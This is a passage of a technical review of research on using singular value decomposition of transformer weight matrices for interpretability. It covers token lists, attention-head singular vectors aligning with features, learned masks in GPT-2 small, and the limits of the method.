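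This test is some of the best evidence in the study because it connects a theme found in the weights to a matching change in the output, but it is small and uses a favourable example close to the end of the model. The edit rarely changed the model's overall behaviour, apparently because many heads and MLPs contribute to the same prediction. Removing a topic from a model would take coordinated edits to many matrices, and Millidge and Black had not worked out how to make them.

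*Beyond Components* is less selective. It learns a number between 0 and 1 for every singular direction of every head and MLP in GPT-2 small, and scales that direction's contribution by it. Researchers can use these numbers to identify which directions matter without first picking a promising token list.

### How far to trust a token list

A model applies its unembedding matrix after the last layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) points out that applying it to a vector from the middle of the model assumes that intermediate states share a space with the output vocabulary. This assumption has some basis, since the residual stream carries each layer's output directly to the end. But later layers also take that output as input, and they may use a direction that marks the subject of a sentence, or an open bracket, even if it doesn't promote any recognisable set of tokens.

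The token list has an even weaker justification for a direction that a layer reads. Its scores cannot be direct effects on the output, and only measure how closely the direction matches each token's vector. The exact way to express such a direction in tokens uses a pseudo-inverse of the embedding matrix, but Dar and colleagues found that this works badly when people look only at the top of the list. They used the transpose instead, because its top tokens capture more of the original vector.

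Even so, the lists of top tokens leave out a lot of information about the singular vectors. Millidge and Black also built a search tool that turned a few words into a vector and looked for singular vectors close to it. When they gave it the top tokens of a known singular vector, the resulting vector had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 with the original.

Manvi and Tajreen (2026), in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, tested the token lists' predictions in Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They cut each weight matrix into blocks of columns, took the SVD of each block, and added the resulting output directions to the residual stream one at a time. They ranked the tokens by how much their logits changed and compared this ranking with the one in the token list. For MLP directions, the rank correlation was close to zero in the first six layers, between 0.35 and 0.69 in layers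 18 to 24, and about 0.91 in the last layer. For attention directions, it was higher early on, reaching 0.53 in one of the first six layers, but only about 0.75 in the last. So when the lists in early layers look like nonsense, as they often did in GPT-2 medium, the projection may be failing and the directions may still be meaningful.

Manvi and Tajreen also tested whether a matrix's top singular vectors are the directions it uses on real text. Over 16,384 tokens from Wikipedia, they measured what share of the squared length of the layer's output lay along each output direction, then subtracted the share for a random direction. In the MLP at layer 12, the average result was 12.2 per cent for block directions and 1.5 per cent for singular vectors of the whole matrix. They concluded that one SVD of the whole matrix is a poor summary of its action on real text.

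These averages are less damaging than they look. Directions from different blocks can overlap, so the same part of the output may be counted more than once. Singular vectors of the whole matrix are perpendicular, so their shares cannot add up to more than 100 per cent. With the paper's default settings, the comparison used 36 directions for this MLP, which limits their average share to 2.8 per cent. An average of 1.5 per cent means the top 36 together carried about 54 per cent of the output, in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Some of that may be a constant that the MLP adds at every token. Still, the total fits the idea that the top singular vectors account for most of what the MLP does.

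### Detectors and effectors

Most of the 2022 results concern one side of each SVD term, while newer work treats both sides as a unit. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) does this for the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Treating the two sides as a unit is exact for an attention head, because nothing nonlinear happens between reading and writing.

MLPs are harder because an activation function comes between the two matrices. A singular vector of the input matrix excites a pattern spread over thousands of neurons. The activation function then acts on each neuron separately, and the output matrix generally doesn't turn the resulting pattern into a single direction. In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Min Xue and Artur Andrzejak decompose each MLP projection matrix separately and call the resulting pairs of singular vectors detector-effector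 units. In each unit, the detector vector picks out a pattern in the matrix's input, and its response controls how strongly the unit writes the matching effector vector.

In the MLP's output matrix, the detector v responds to a pattern of neuron activity, and the effector u is a direction in the residual stream. Ignoring the final normalisation, a unit with singular value σ contributes σ(v · a)(w · u) directly to a token's logit, where a is the vector of neuron activations and w is the token's unembedding row. A unit with a large singular value therefore contributes nothing on inputs where v · a is zero, and a unit with a small one may contribute a lot if v · a and w · u are large.

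Xue and Andrzejak's Subspace Contribution Analysis estimates how much each unit directly contributes to a model's predictions, and they used it to identify the dominant pathways in GPT-2 family models. It improves on a token list by taking account of what the model does on a given input. This requires running the model, so the method depends on data even though it needs no training. It also leaves out whatever later layers do with a unit's output, which may be most of the unit's effect in early layers. The units also have the advantage of adding up to exactly what the matrix does, whereas an SAE's reconstruction leaves an error. But this is true of every SVD, including that of a random matrix, so it can't show that the units correspond to features.

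### Decomposing the output matrix

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, computed the SVD of the unembedding matrix for three open models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B. The unembedding matrix acts on the last activation before the model chooses a token, so this method avoids the problem of reading a middle layer through the output vocabulary. Each output singular vector contains one number for every token, so it doesn't need to be projected onto the vocabulary. When the activation lies along the matching input direction, those numbers, multiplied by the singular value, are the token logits.

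Miyashita took the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each of the first 30 singular vectors. He measured how well the tokens in each list belonged together by averaging the cosine similarity between the unembedding rows of every pair.

| Model | First singular value ÷ second | Average cluster score | Highest cluster score | Tokens in that cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.9 | 0.14 | 0.30 | punctuation and common words |
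| Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 | 0.39 | 0.88 | old English spellings with the long s |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 5.9 | 0.25 | about 0.65 | Korean characters |

Many of the lists are easy to interpret. GPT-OSS has one for words found in formal specifications ("VALID", "REQUIRED") and another for programming terms ("Arguments", "Dependencies"). Gemma has a list of adverbs that convey a writer's attitude, such as "ironically", "obviously" and "inevitably". But the cluster score is a poor guide to how interpretable a list is. The adverbs scored only 0.28, less than half as much as a group of Korean characters that share a script but not a meaning.

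Miyashita takes the old spellings in Gemma as a sign that digitised books from before the nineteenth century had a dominant influence on the matrix. Such books must at least have been in the text used to build Gemma's vocabulary, or the tokens would not exist. But the high score could also arise because long-s spellings were rare in Gemma's training data. Rare tokens tend to end up with similar rows, which might explain why these cluster so tightly. In GPT-2 medium, the first singular vector often had the rarest tokens at one end.

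The study also looks at "glitch tokens", which are vocabulary entries that appeared rarely or never in a model's training data and can make its output erratic. Miyashita scores each token by summing the absolute values of its entries across all the singular vectors, weighted by singular value. A low score mostly means that the token's row in the weight matrix has a small norm. In GPT-OSS, the lowest-scoring tokens, about 5 per cent of the total, included unused entries, Chinese lottery spam and one glitch token that users had already reported. He did not test the score against a labelled set of glitch tokens.

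Miyashita compared models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Gemma's token lists did not change. In Qwen, some lists of brackets and punctuation became lists of Turkish, Korean and English words, and he concluded that post-training had given those directions a new role. But his code reads only the highest scores in each vector, and a vector's sign is arbitrary. If the sign flipped between the two versions of Qwen, the code would return the tokens that had scored lowest before, and the list would change completely even if the direction had not moved.

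Several Qwen vectors also had top tokens that Miyashita considered too offensive to print, both before and after post-training. He argues that developers should inspect the output matrix before releasing a model. This seems reasonable as a quick search for unwanted vocabulary, but developers would learn little from it about how the model behaves. Post-training can leave the output matrix unchanged and alter the earlier layers so that activations seldom point in those directions.

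## When an attention head's singular vectors match its features

Millidge and Black learned little from token lists about QK matrices, which determine where a head attends. Later researchers learned more by checking how the matrices' singular vectors respond to real activations. They also developed the first theory of why a singular vector should point along a feature.

In a QK matrix, both sides of each SVD term read from the residual stream. If r is the activation at the current token and s is the activation at an earlier one, the attention score is

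σ₁(r · u₁)(v₁ · s) + σ₂(r · u₂)(v₂ · s) + σ₃(r · u₃)(v₃ · s) + …

A term is large only when r has a large component along u and s has a large component along the matching v. If u marked places where a name should come next, and v marked names, that one term would make the head attend from those places to earlier names. Singular vector–feature alignment means that u and v lie close to the directions the model uses to represent two such features.

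### Channels between heads

Most of the evidence comes from one task, indirect object identification (IOI), in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Cunningham and colleagues' test with Alice and Bob was a version of this task. In 2022, Wang and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small does it. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, and inhibition heads use this to make a later group, the name movers, attend less to the repeated name. The name movers then copy the other name to the output. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and a residual stream of 768 dimensions, and each head has at most 64 singular pairs. Head 9.9, a name mover, is head 9 in layer 9, counting both from zero.

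Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for these connections in the weights. They started with the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had proposed in 2021. The score compares the size of the product of an earlier head's matrix and a later head's matrix with the sizes of the two matrices, so it should be high when the later head reads from directions the earlier one writes to. On whole matrices the score was mostly noise, and heads known to work together often scored no higher than random pairs. Merullo and colleagues then split each earlier head's OV matrix into its SVD terms and scored the terms separately. One term of inhibition head 8.6 had a score with head 9.9 five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's terms.

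Head 9.9 attends more to the right name than to the wrong one, and deleting the highest-scoring term from an inhibition head usually reduced this difference by 7 to 14 per cent. Replacing the output of head 8.10 with a vector along a single singular direction, and varying that vector's length, was enough to switch head 9.9 from one name to the other. The direction selected a name by its position in the sentence, regardless of whose name it was.

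The study found no such channel in its one example of a head that affects which earlier tokens a later head attends to, and it relied on connections that others had already mapped. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, measured how much the whole 64-dimensional spaces of two heads overlap, ignoring the singular values. This measure also picked out the known IOI heads more clearly than the composition score did. Some of the noise in the composition score may therefore come from the weight it gives to large singular values, which would be a simpler explanation for part of the study's success. Separating the individual directions may not be the only way to reduce that noise.

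### A toy model with one attention head

In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) built a model in which they could see both the features and the singular vectors, because nobody knows the true features of GPT-2. They added an attention head to the small autoencoder from "Toy Models of Superposition". The head compares a query token with several key tokens, each of which is a sum of feature directions. They chose certain pairs of features and trained the head to attend to a key token when the query token contains one feature of a pair and the key token contains the other. Training minimises the reconstruction error and the attention error together, so the model learns the feature directions and the QK matrix at the same time.

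Their first runs had 20 features in 10 dimensions. Without the head, the features formed ten pairs, each with its own dimension, and the two features in a pair pointed in opposite directions. The researchers then added a head that had to respond to one combination, w₀ in the query and w₁ in the key. After training, its QK matrix had one large singular value, with the matching query-side singular vector along w₀ and the key-side one along w₁. Both w₀ and w₁ were now perpendicular to every other feature, and the remaining 18 features shared the other eight dimensions.

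Franco and colleagues attribute this move to the reconstruction error, which rises when features overlap. But this error was also present without the head, where it allowed another feature to point opposite w₀. The head adds a constraint because its score is linear in each token, so any direction that reads w₀ also gets a negative reading from a feature pointing the opposite way. The autoencoder can remove negative readings with its ReLU, but the head can't. For the head to detect w₀ cleanly, the other features therefore have to leave a dimension free. The reconstruction error is then lowest when w₀ points straight along that dimension.

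When there are several pairs, they align in order of importance. In a run with four pairs, the first query-side singular vector reached its final position at around step 1,500 of 10,000. The second kept moving until about step 4,000, after which the feature it matched abruptly turned perpendicular to the first. This turn need not make the attention worse, because the singular vector can move with the feature. Franco and colleagues also prove a version of the result for two pairs. If the first pair is already aligned and a perpendicular arrangement gives the best possible attention, then the best overall solution is perpendicular. The proof adds an explicit penalty for overlap to the training objective, so it mostly confirms that the penalty need not conflict with the attention target.

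A larger run had 100 features in 50 dimensions, with 20 pairs for the head to detect. The target scores fell steadily from the first pair to the last. All 40 features in these pairs aligned with singular vectors, and the singular values had the same order as the target scores. The result held when the researchers varied the number of features, the size of the head, the number of key tokens, the random seed and the balance between the two errors. When a head had more pairs to detect than dimensions, the least important pairs shared a singular vector.

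Each feature that is perpendicular to all the others takes up a whole dimension. If 40 of 100 features have a dimension each in a 50-dimensional space, the other 60 must share the remaining ten. This can work with one head, but a single layer of GPT-2 small has 12 heads, each with 64 query-side and 64 key-side singular vectors, which makes 1,536 directions in a space of 768 dimensions. These directions could all match mutually perpendicular features only if many heads used the same features. Franco and colleagues note that they studied only one head, and that how several heads divide features between them is an open question.

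Features in the toy model are also much more common than most features of text. By default, each is present in 52 per cent of tokens, so a typical token contains about ten. Alignment persisted as the researchers made features rarer, but failed when each was present in only about 4 per cent of tokens. Arabic script was about 30 times rarer than that in Bricken and colleagues' data. Franco and colleagues attribute the failure to pairs that occur too rarely for the model to learn them. Alignment appeared sooner in training when features were more common, so longer training might extend it to rarer ones.

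### What the theorem says

The main theorem covers a head that has to detect one feature x₁ in the query and one feature y₁ in the key, among many others that it should ignore. The answer depends on how the features are spread out, which the Gram matrix records:

G = x₁x₁ᵀ + x₂x₂ᵀ + x₃x₃ᵀ + …

According to the theorem, the trained QK matrix has rank one. Its query-side singular vector points along G⁻¹x₁, where x₁ is the feature direction and G is the Gram matrix of the query features. The key-side singular vector has the same form, with y₁ and the key features in place of x₁ and the query features.

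Suppose there are only two query features, x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. Their Gram matrix has the rows (1.36, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.64). Multiplying x₁ by the inverse of this matrix gives (1, −0.75), which becomes (0.8, −0.6) when scaled to length 1. This singular vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with x₁ and 0 with x₂.

The tilted direction detects x₁ more accurately. A token with both features has the activation (1.6, 0.8). Reading along x₁ gives 1.6, which is too high because x₂ has a component along x₁. Reading along (1, −0.75) gives 1, the correct strength. SAE encoder directions tilt away from their decoder directions for the same reason. If we know the Gram matrix G, we can undo the tilt. Multiplying (0.8, −0.6) by G gives (0.8, 0), which points along x₁ again.

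The formula contains an inverse because the head needs a vector u whose dot product is 1 with x₁ and 0 with every other feature. When there are more features than dimensions, usually no vector meets all of these conditions, and G⁻¹x₁ is the closest by least squares. Franco and colleagues build their target attention from this solution and prove that recovering it is the unique best result of training. The proof first shows that two heads produce the same attention only if their scores differ by a constant for each query. If the tokens vary in every direction, the two QK matrices must then be equal. Because the target is built from this solution, the theorem doesn't show that a head would reach it from every target that depends on x₁ and y₁. The theorem also assumes that the features occur independently, equally often and always at the same strength.

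Alignment is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions, because the Gram matrix G is then a multiple of the identity and its inverse changes only lengths. In the earlier SAE example, the triangle's three feature directions overlap, but G is 1.5 times the identity, so a head that detected the first feature would have a singular vector exactly along it. This vector would still give readings of −0.5 on the other two features, so an aligned singular vector isn't necessarily a clean detector. A single feature can therefore match a singular vector without being perpendicular to the other features. Features that match different singular vectors of the same head must be perpendicular to each other, because those singular vectors are perpendicular by definition.

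### When features are spread unevenly

Features in real models are probably not spread evenly. Franco and colleagues estimated how uneven they are in GPT-2 small, using 24,576 SAE decoder directions per layer as stand-ins for the features. The Gram matrix's largest deviation from an even spread ranged from 10 to 55 depending on the layer, so the most crowded direction held between 11 and 56 times its even share of the features' total squared length.

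A second theorem guarantees approximate alignment when the deviation is small. If the query and key features deviate equally, the theorem gives a meaningful bound only for deviations below about 0.11, well below the values measured in GPT-2. The researchers therefore tested larger deviations in the toy model. They fixed 20 features in ten dimensions, stretched the space along a random direction by varying amounts, and trained only the head. Across the range measured in GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between the features and their closest singular vectors stayed above 0.75.

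This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The score takes the best match among all ten singular vectors, and in ten dimensions the best match among ten random perpendicular directions averages about 0.61. A score of 0.75 is better than chance, but many of the singular vectors must have pointed well away from their features. The test also stretched the space along only one direction, while the SAE directions may be uneven in many ways, some of which may come from the SAE's training.

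In the worked example, multiplying the singular vectors by the Gram matrix made them match the features considerably better. Under the theorem's assumptions, the Gram matrix is proportional to the covariance of the activations, so in a real model we could make this correction using recorded activations, without an SAE or prior knowledge of the features. The corrected vectors would then depend on the activations as well as the weights.

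Many recent models use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate the query and key by an amount that depends on each token's position, so the effective QK matrix changes with the distance between the tokens. For this reason, Merullo and colleagues could not apply their score to such models. In a small test with RoPE, Franco and colleagues still found alignment with the singular vectors of the QK matrix for distance zero. They found it for three pairs whose targets did not depend on position and for one whose target did.

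### Sparse attention decomposition

In a real model, we don't know the features' directions, so we have to test indirectly whether singular vectors match them. If each singular pair matches a pair of features, and only a few of the relevant features are present in two tokens, then a few terms of the SVD should account for most of the attention between those tokens.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, first proposed this as a hypothesis. On IOI prompts in GPT-2 small, they split each attention score into its 64 terms and discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. This typically left 20 or fewer terms, and often just two or three. Merullo and colleagues had picked one or two directions per head by hand, mostly from the weights, but Franco and Crovella found that the directions that matter change with the input.

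In the 2026 study, Franco and colleagues refined the measure by subtracting the average score of the other tokens before splitting the result into terms, because attention depends only on how a token's score compares with its competitors' scores. They ran copies of Pythia-160M saved during training on an IOI prompt and followed 12 heads that earlier work had linked to the task. The contributions became much more concentrated as training went on, along a curve much like the toy model's. The effect was strong in some heads but not in others.

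A matrix with a few very large singular values could produce such concentration without any alignment. The researchers ruled this out by randomly rotating the singular vectors while keeping the singular values, which made the trend towards concentration disappear. They also found that the largest contributions often came from singular vectors with some of the smallest singular values. The usual practice of reading only the top 30 or 50 singular vectors can therefore miss the largest contributions, at least in QK matrices.

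A simpler measure is the smallest number of terms whose sum reaches the total. For the Pythia heads this was usually between one and four, and it fell during training. It was also small for most heads in GPT-2 small, over 128 IOI prompts. The count is weaker evidence than the rotation test because the terms can have either sign. If the contributions are 5, 3, −2, 1 and −1, the first two are enough to reach the total of 6, even though the third is not negligible. With 64 random contributions of mixed sign, the largest three or four would typically reach a positive total too.

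The rotation test shows that trained heads use particular singular vectors on particular inputs, but not that those vectors are feature directions. In the worked example, the singular vector has a cosine similarity of only 0.8 with x₁, yet the whole attention score comes from a single term, as it would if the similarity were 0.4. Sparse attention decomposition is therefore good evidence that singular vectors act as separate detectors, but weaker evidence that they point along the features they detect.

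Franco and colleagues say that examining features directly in real models was outside the scope of their study. They also say that some singular vectors might follow "cone directions", which many features share. Subtracting the average of the other tokens removes a component that all the keys share, but it doesn't change the query side.

### Several roles in one head

*Beyond Components* uses its learned numbers between 0 and 1, or masks, to find which singular directions of GPT-2 small a task needs. Training chooses the masks to minimise

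KL(original ‖ masked) + λ(m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + …)

The first term, the KL divergence, measures how far the masked model's predictions are from the original model's. The second term pushes the masks towards zero. In MLPs and OV matrices, a direction with a low mask mainly receives activations from an altered version of the prompt, such as one with different names. In QK matrices, a low mask only weakens the direction.

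The researchers tested three tasks. The first is IOI. In the second, the model has to supply "he" or "she" after an unfinished sentence such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't". In the third, Greater-Than, the model is given the start year of an event and the first two digits of its end year, and has to complete the end year so that it is later than the start year.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Same prediction as the full model | Accuracy, full → masked |
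|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 8.7% | 0.21 | 77% | 79% → 70% |
| Gender pronouns | 3.2% | 0.13 | 86% | 77% → 75% |
| Greater-Than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 33% | not given |

A small share of the directions preserves much of the model's behaviour on IOI and pronouns. Agreement is low on Greater-Than, but the masked model may still be choosing correct answers, because many end years are correct. We can't tell without an accuracy figure. "Kept" means a mask above 0.01, so it includes directions that the mask has almost switched off. Most of the other directions still carry information from an altered prompt of the same form, so the 8.7 per cent are better described as the directions that need information from the actual names than as a complete mechanism for the task.

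The masks also suggest that one head can do several things at once. Wang and colleagues had classed head 9.6 as a name mover. *Beyond Components* describes three singular directions in its QK matrix:

- The first responds to the first token of the text, with scores 20 to 25 times as high as for later tokens. Its mask is 0.53.
- The seventh separates names from actions. Names score 3.5 on average, and words such as "went" and "gave" score −4.4. Its mask is 0.64.
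- The twenty-eighth responds to names, and more strongly to a first mention than to a repeat. "Kevin" scores 5.2 the first time and 2.1 the second. Its mask is 0.97.

The first of these may not represent anything about the text. Franco and Crovella point out that heads usually attend to the first token when they have nothing useful to add, and *Beyond Components* found similar directions in other heads and tasks. The other two look more like features. The direction with the highest mask ranks well down the list of singular values, as Franco and colleagues also saw in Pythia. In head 9.9, the second mention of a name scores 2.3 points lower than the first on another direction, which might help the model avoid repeating the wrong name.

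In the pronoun task, a singular direction's top tokens don't always show whether it distinguishes sentences about men from sentences about women. One direction in the OV matrix of head 11.7 has the top tokens "herself", "Her" and "her", but its mask is close to zero because it is about equally active for both kinds of sentence. Its singular value is 22, far larger than those of the other pronoun directions examined, so someone looking only at the weights would pick it first. A direction in head 10.9 with similar top tokens and a singular value of 9 does distinguish the two kinds of sentence, and its mask is 1.

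To test whether the pronoun directions cause the prediction, the researchers replaced their activity in each prompt with its average in prompts of the opposite gender. This changed 84 per cent of "he" predictions to "she", but only 5 per cent of "she" predictions to "he". When they also multiplied the singular values by five, every prediction flipped. The first result is good evidence that the directions cause the prediction in "he" prompts. The amplified result is weaker evidence about normal operation, because a strong enough push along a direction that promotes "he" should produce "he" whatever role that direction usually has.

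The researchers acknowledge that they have no formal justification for assuming that singular directions correspond to separate subroutines. Their masks can only strengthen or weaken singular directions, so the results can't show that another set of directions would work less well. The sparse masks did match the model's predictions better than random selections of singular directions or the ones with the largest singular values. A fairer test of the SVD itself would be to learn masks for a rotated set of directions, as Franco and colleagues did for attention. The study also covers only GPT-2 small on three standard tasks with fixed sentence patterns.

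### From singular directions to descriptions

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026), Franco, Rohr and colleagues, whose group also produced the alignment theorem, try to attach meanings to singular directions in larger models. They start from a single case of a head attending to a token. They split the residual stream into the outputs of all the earlier components and project each output onto each of the head's singular vectors. They then remove these pieces one by one, the most influential first, until the head no longer attends to the token. On all three tasks above, most of the signals they found between components this way used a single singular direction.

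To interpret a signal, they collected the passages of ordinary text in which it was strongest and asked a language model to describe what the passages had in common. A judge model then tried to tell these passages from random ones using the description. Its median accuracy was 0.70 for GPT-2 small, 0.65 for Pythia-160M and 0.60 for Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.76 for SAE latents in an earlier study using the same kind of test. SAEs have an advantage here because their training is meant to separate features.

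These descriptions helped explain a difference between two kinds of IOI prompt. In one, the giver is named first, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave". Four heads in GPT-2 small add a signal to "Kelly" that the language model described as marking the second item in a parallel pair, and head 9.9 attends to "Kelly" because of it. When the giver is named second, head 9.9 instead receives signals about parallel structure more generally. This fits Merullo and colleagues' finding that an inhibition head picks out names by position. The researchers consider their descriptions suggestive but not conclusive, since a language model both wrote and judged them.

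They counted a signal as interpretable if the judge accepted its description significantly more often for the strongest passages than for random ones. Even by this fairly lenient standard, the share of interpretable signals was 63 per cent in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma 2 2B. All the signals came from IOI prompts, so the figures don't measure how often singular directions have a clear meaning when a model reads ordinary text.

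## What singular vectors miss

The SVD gives one answer for each matrix, with no training data and almost no settings to choose, because it requires the input directions to be perpendicular to one another, and the output directions likewise. This requirement does little harm if a model's features are few and nearly perpendicular. Otherwise, the singular vectors may be mixtures of features, even though the full decomposition still reproduces the matrix exactly.

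### More features than directions

A matrix has no more singular pairs than its rank. In GPT-2 small, the limit is 768 for an MLP matrix and 64 for the QK or OV matrix of one head. Franco and colleagues used SAEs as stand-ins for GPT-2 small's features, and those SAEs have 24,576 decoder directions per layer. Some of those directions may not correspond to real features, but even a tenth of them would outnumber the singular pairs of any one of these matrices.

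The 768 input directions of an MLP matrix still form a complete set of axes, so together they can describe any activation exactly. But a feature that lies along none of them is spread across many, and a linear readout recovers it inefficiently. Shi and colleagues review results showing that a single linear map that reads back every combination of active features needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in the number of active features. A search for a sparse combination can work with a number of dimensions proportional to the number of active features, up to a logarithmic factor.

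One reply is that a single head may need only a few features. Franco and colleagues overloaded a five-dimensional head in their toy model by giving it up to ten pairs of features to detect. The least important pairs shared the smallest singular vector, while most of the other vectors still matched one pair each. The head could not distinguish the features that shared a vector, so it could mistakenly match a query feature from one pair with a key feature from another. The top singular vectors may therefore still match one pair each in an overloaded head, at least when some features are clearly more important than others, as the toy model was designed to ensure.

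A model also has many matrices. Halfway through GPT-2 small, the first six layers have written to the residual stream, and their heads and MLPs supply 9,216 output singular vectors. The last six layers have yet to read from it, and their heads and MLPs supply 18,432 input singular vectors. Together these make 27,648 candidate directions, slightly more than the SAE dictionary has.

This total overstates the variety, since Franco and colleagues cite evidence that some singular vectors are nearly identical across heads. It also doesn't show that the features are among the candidates, because random matrices of the same shapes would have just as many. Another way around the limit is to learn a decomposition with more parts than the matrix's rank. Linsefors and Sharkey (2026) published related work in May.

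### Features that overlap

Suppose a matrix reads along two feature directions, f₁ = (1, 0) and f₂ = (0.6, 0.8), and writes to two perpendicular output directions, e₁ and e₂:

W = 2e₁f₁ᵀ + e₂f₂ᵀ

The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The input singular vectors of W are about (0.99, 0.13) and (−0.13, 0.99). The first has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with f₁, so the SVD finds the stronger feature almost exactly. The weaker feature, f₂, is split almost evenly between the two vectors, with a similarity of 0.70 to the first and only 0.72 to the second.

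No perpendicular pair can match both features exactly, but some pairs come closer than the singular vectors do. In the best pair, each vector has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with its feature. The SVD isn't designed to find this pair. Its first vector is the direction that the matrix stretches most, which is tilted from f₁ towards f₂ because the matrix responds to both features along a direction between them. The second vector must be perpendicular to the first, so it is tilted further away from f₂.

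If both strengths are 1, the top singular vector is the average of the two features, scaled to length 1, and has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. The second singular vector lies along their difference. A token list for the first vector might show a theme the features share, and a list for the second might show a contrast between them. Both lists could be readable even though neither vector is a feature.

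The example uses a large overlap, but in a space with hundreds of dimensions, most pairs of features may be much closer to perpendicular. With an overlap of 0.05 and strengths of 2 and 1, the first singular vector is only about 1 degree from its feature, and the second is about 4 degrees from its feature.

Features that tend to occur together are a harder case. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the autoencoder from "Toy Models of Superposition" on data from real text instead of independent artificial features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a stretch of Wikipedia text. When the autoencoder compressed these inputs into 200 dimensions, the directions for related words formed clusters, such as verbs, proper names and sports. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but came back when the researchers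 added weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training language models.

The clusters form because overlap between related words can help. A passage that contains "December" is more likely to contain "Christmas", so a reading of "Christmas" that picks up some of "December" is often right. Clustering also needs smaller weights. Storing 10,000 words separately at full strength takes a total squared weight of about 10,000, while storing only the main patterns of co-occurrence in 200 dimensions takes about 200.

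If language models do the same, the features that an SVD blends will often be related, which might partly explain why so many singular vectors have broad themes. But Franco and colleagues' toy model is evidence against this, because the features its attention head needed became perpendicular to one another. Those features occurred independently, so the result may not apply to words like "December" and "Christmas". Neither toy model combines an attention head with correlated features.

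### Singular values that are nearly equal

The SVD can also fail to single out features that are exactly perpendicular. Take the earlier example of a head that turns p into a and q into b, with p perpendicular to q and a to b, but give both pairs a strength of 3. The OV matrix is

3apᵀ + 3bqᵀ

but it is also

3a′p′ᵀ + 3b′q′ᵀ

where p′ = (p + q)/√2 and q′ = (p − q)/√2, and a′ and b′ are the same combinations of a and b. Both forms are valid SVDs, and so is the result of rotating the two pairs by any other angle. The matrix determines the plane that contains the two features, but an SVD can't tell us where in that plane they lie.

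Exact ties are unlikely in trained weights, but near ties cause a similar problem. A commenter on Millidge and Black's 2022 work pointed out that when two singular values are close, a little noise in the matrix can thoroughly mix their vectors. A small overlap between features has the same effect. In the earlier example with an overlap of 0.05, changing the strengths from 2 and 1 to 1.05 and 1 increases the angle between the first singular vector and its feature from about 1 degree to about 21 degrees.

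The commenter saw a plot in which nearly all of an OV matrix's singular values seemed to be about 10 or about 0. A matrix like that is close to a projection, which passes on everything in one subspace equally and blocks the rest, so its individual singular vectors mean very little. Millidge replied that the plot was misleading because a head's OV matrix has a rank of only 64, and the sudden drop after the 64th value had stretched the scale. When replotted without the drop, the values fell roughly exponentially to about 0.6 and were far enough apart that he did not expect instability.

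This reply answers the claim that the matrix is nearly a projection, but it only partly removes the worry. If 64 values fall from about 10 to about 0.6 at a steady rate, each is only a little over 4 per cent smaller than the one before. In the two-feature example, where the strengths differed by only 5 per cent, a slight overlap was enough to turn the vectors by more than 20 degrees.

The values are even closer together in the QK matrices of GPT-2 small. *Singular Value Structure of Transformer Attention Heads*, a blog post marked as a work in progress, reports that the largest squared singular value in most heads is only about four times the smallest. The singular values in these heads therefore span a factor of about two, and consecutive values differ by roughly 1 per cent on average. Most heads had a spread close to that of random matrices with the same shape. The exceptions were mainly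 in the early layers, where some heads had a few much larger values. Heads in larger models tended to concentrate more of their total strength in fewer directions.

Franco and colleagues' rotation test on Pythia-160M is the best evidence that singular vectors can still be useful when their singular values are close together. In that test, the original singular vectors gave more concentrated attention scores than randomly rotated ones. But the rotations mixed all the singular vectors in a head. Rotating only those with similar singular values would show more directly whether the SVD finds the right directions among them.

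When several singular vectors have similar singular values, we can treat them as a group and look for features in the subspace they span. This subspace is more stable than the individual vectors as long as there is a clear gap between the group's singular values and the rest. Franco and colleagues allow for a feature that occupies several singular vectors, but the SVD alone doesn't provide enough information to find a single feature direction within the group.

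### Large and small singular values

A larger singular value may not mean a more important direction, although researchers usually read an SVD as if it did, starting with the largest values. In GPT-2 medium, the first singular vectors are uninformative, and in Pythia's attention heads, small singular values make large contributions.

*Small Singular Values Matter* looked for signs of learning across the whole range of singular values in BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. It compared them with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives the range expected for a large random matrix. For a matrix with m rows and n columns, where m is the smaller number, the singular values should lie between

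s(1 − √(m/n)) and s(1 + √(m/n))

where s depends on the typical size of the entries. The larger dimension of BERT's MLP matrices is four times the smaller, so the range is from 0.5s to 1.5s. Values above or below it suggest that training has changed the matrix. For a square matrix the lower limit is zero, so no value can be unusually small.

One of BERT's MLP input matrices had singular values outside the range at both ends. The study compared each of the matrix's input singular vectors with the closest principal component of the activations. The cosine similarity was above 0.5 for vectors at both ends and much lower in between. The best match among 768 random directions would have a similarity of only about 0.1. In Pythia, the overlap at the large end began to appear within the first 1,000 training steps, while the overlap at the small end came much later.

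A model can learn an unusually small singular value. If activations vary a lot along some direction but a layer needs little of that variation, training can shrink the matrix's response to it. The response may still matter, because a weak response to a large component can produce a sizeable output.

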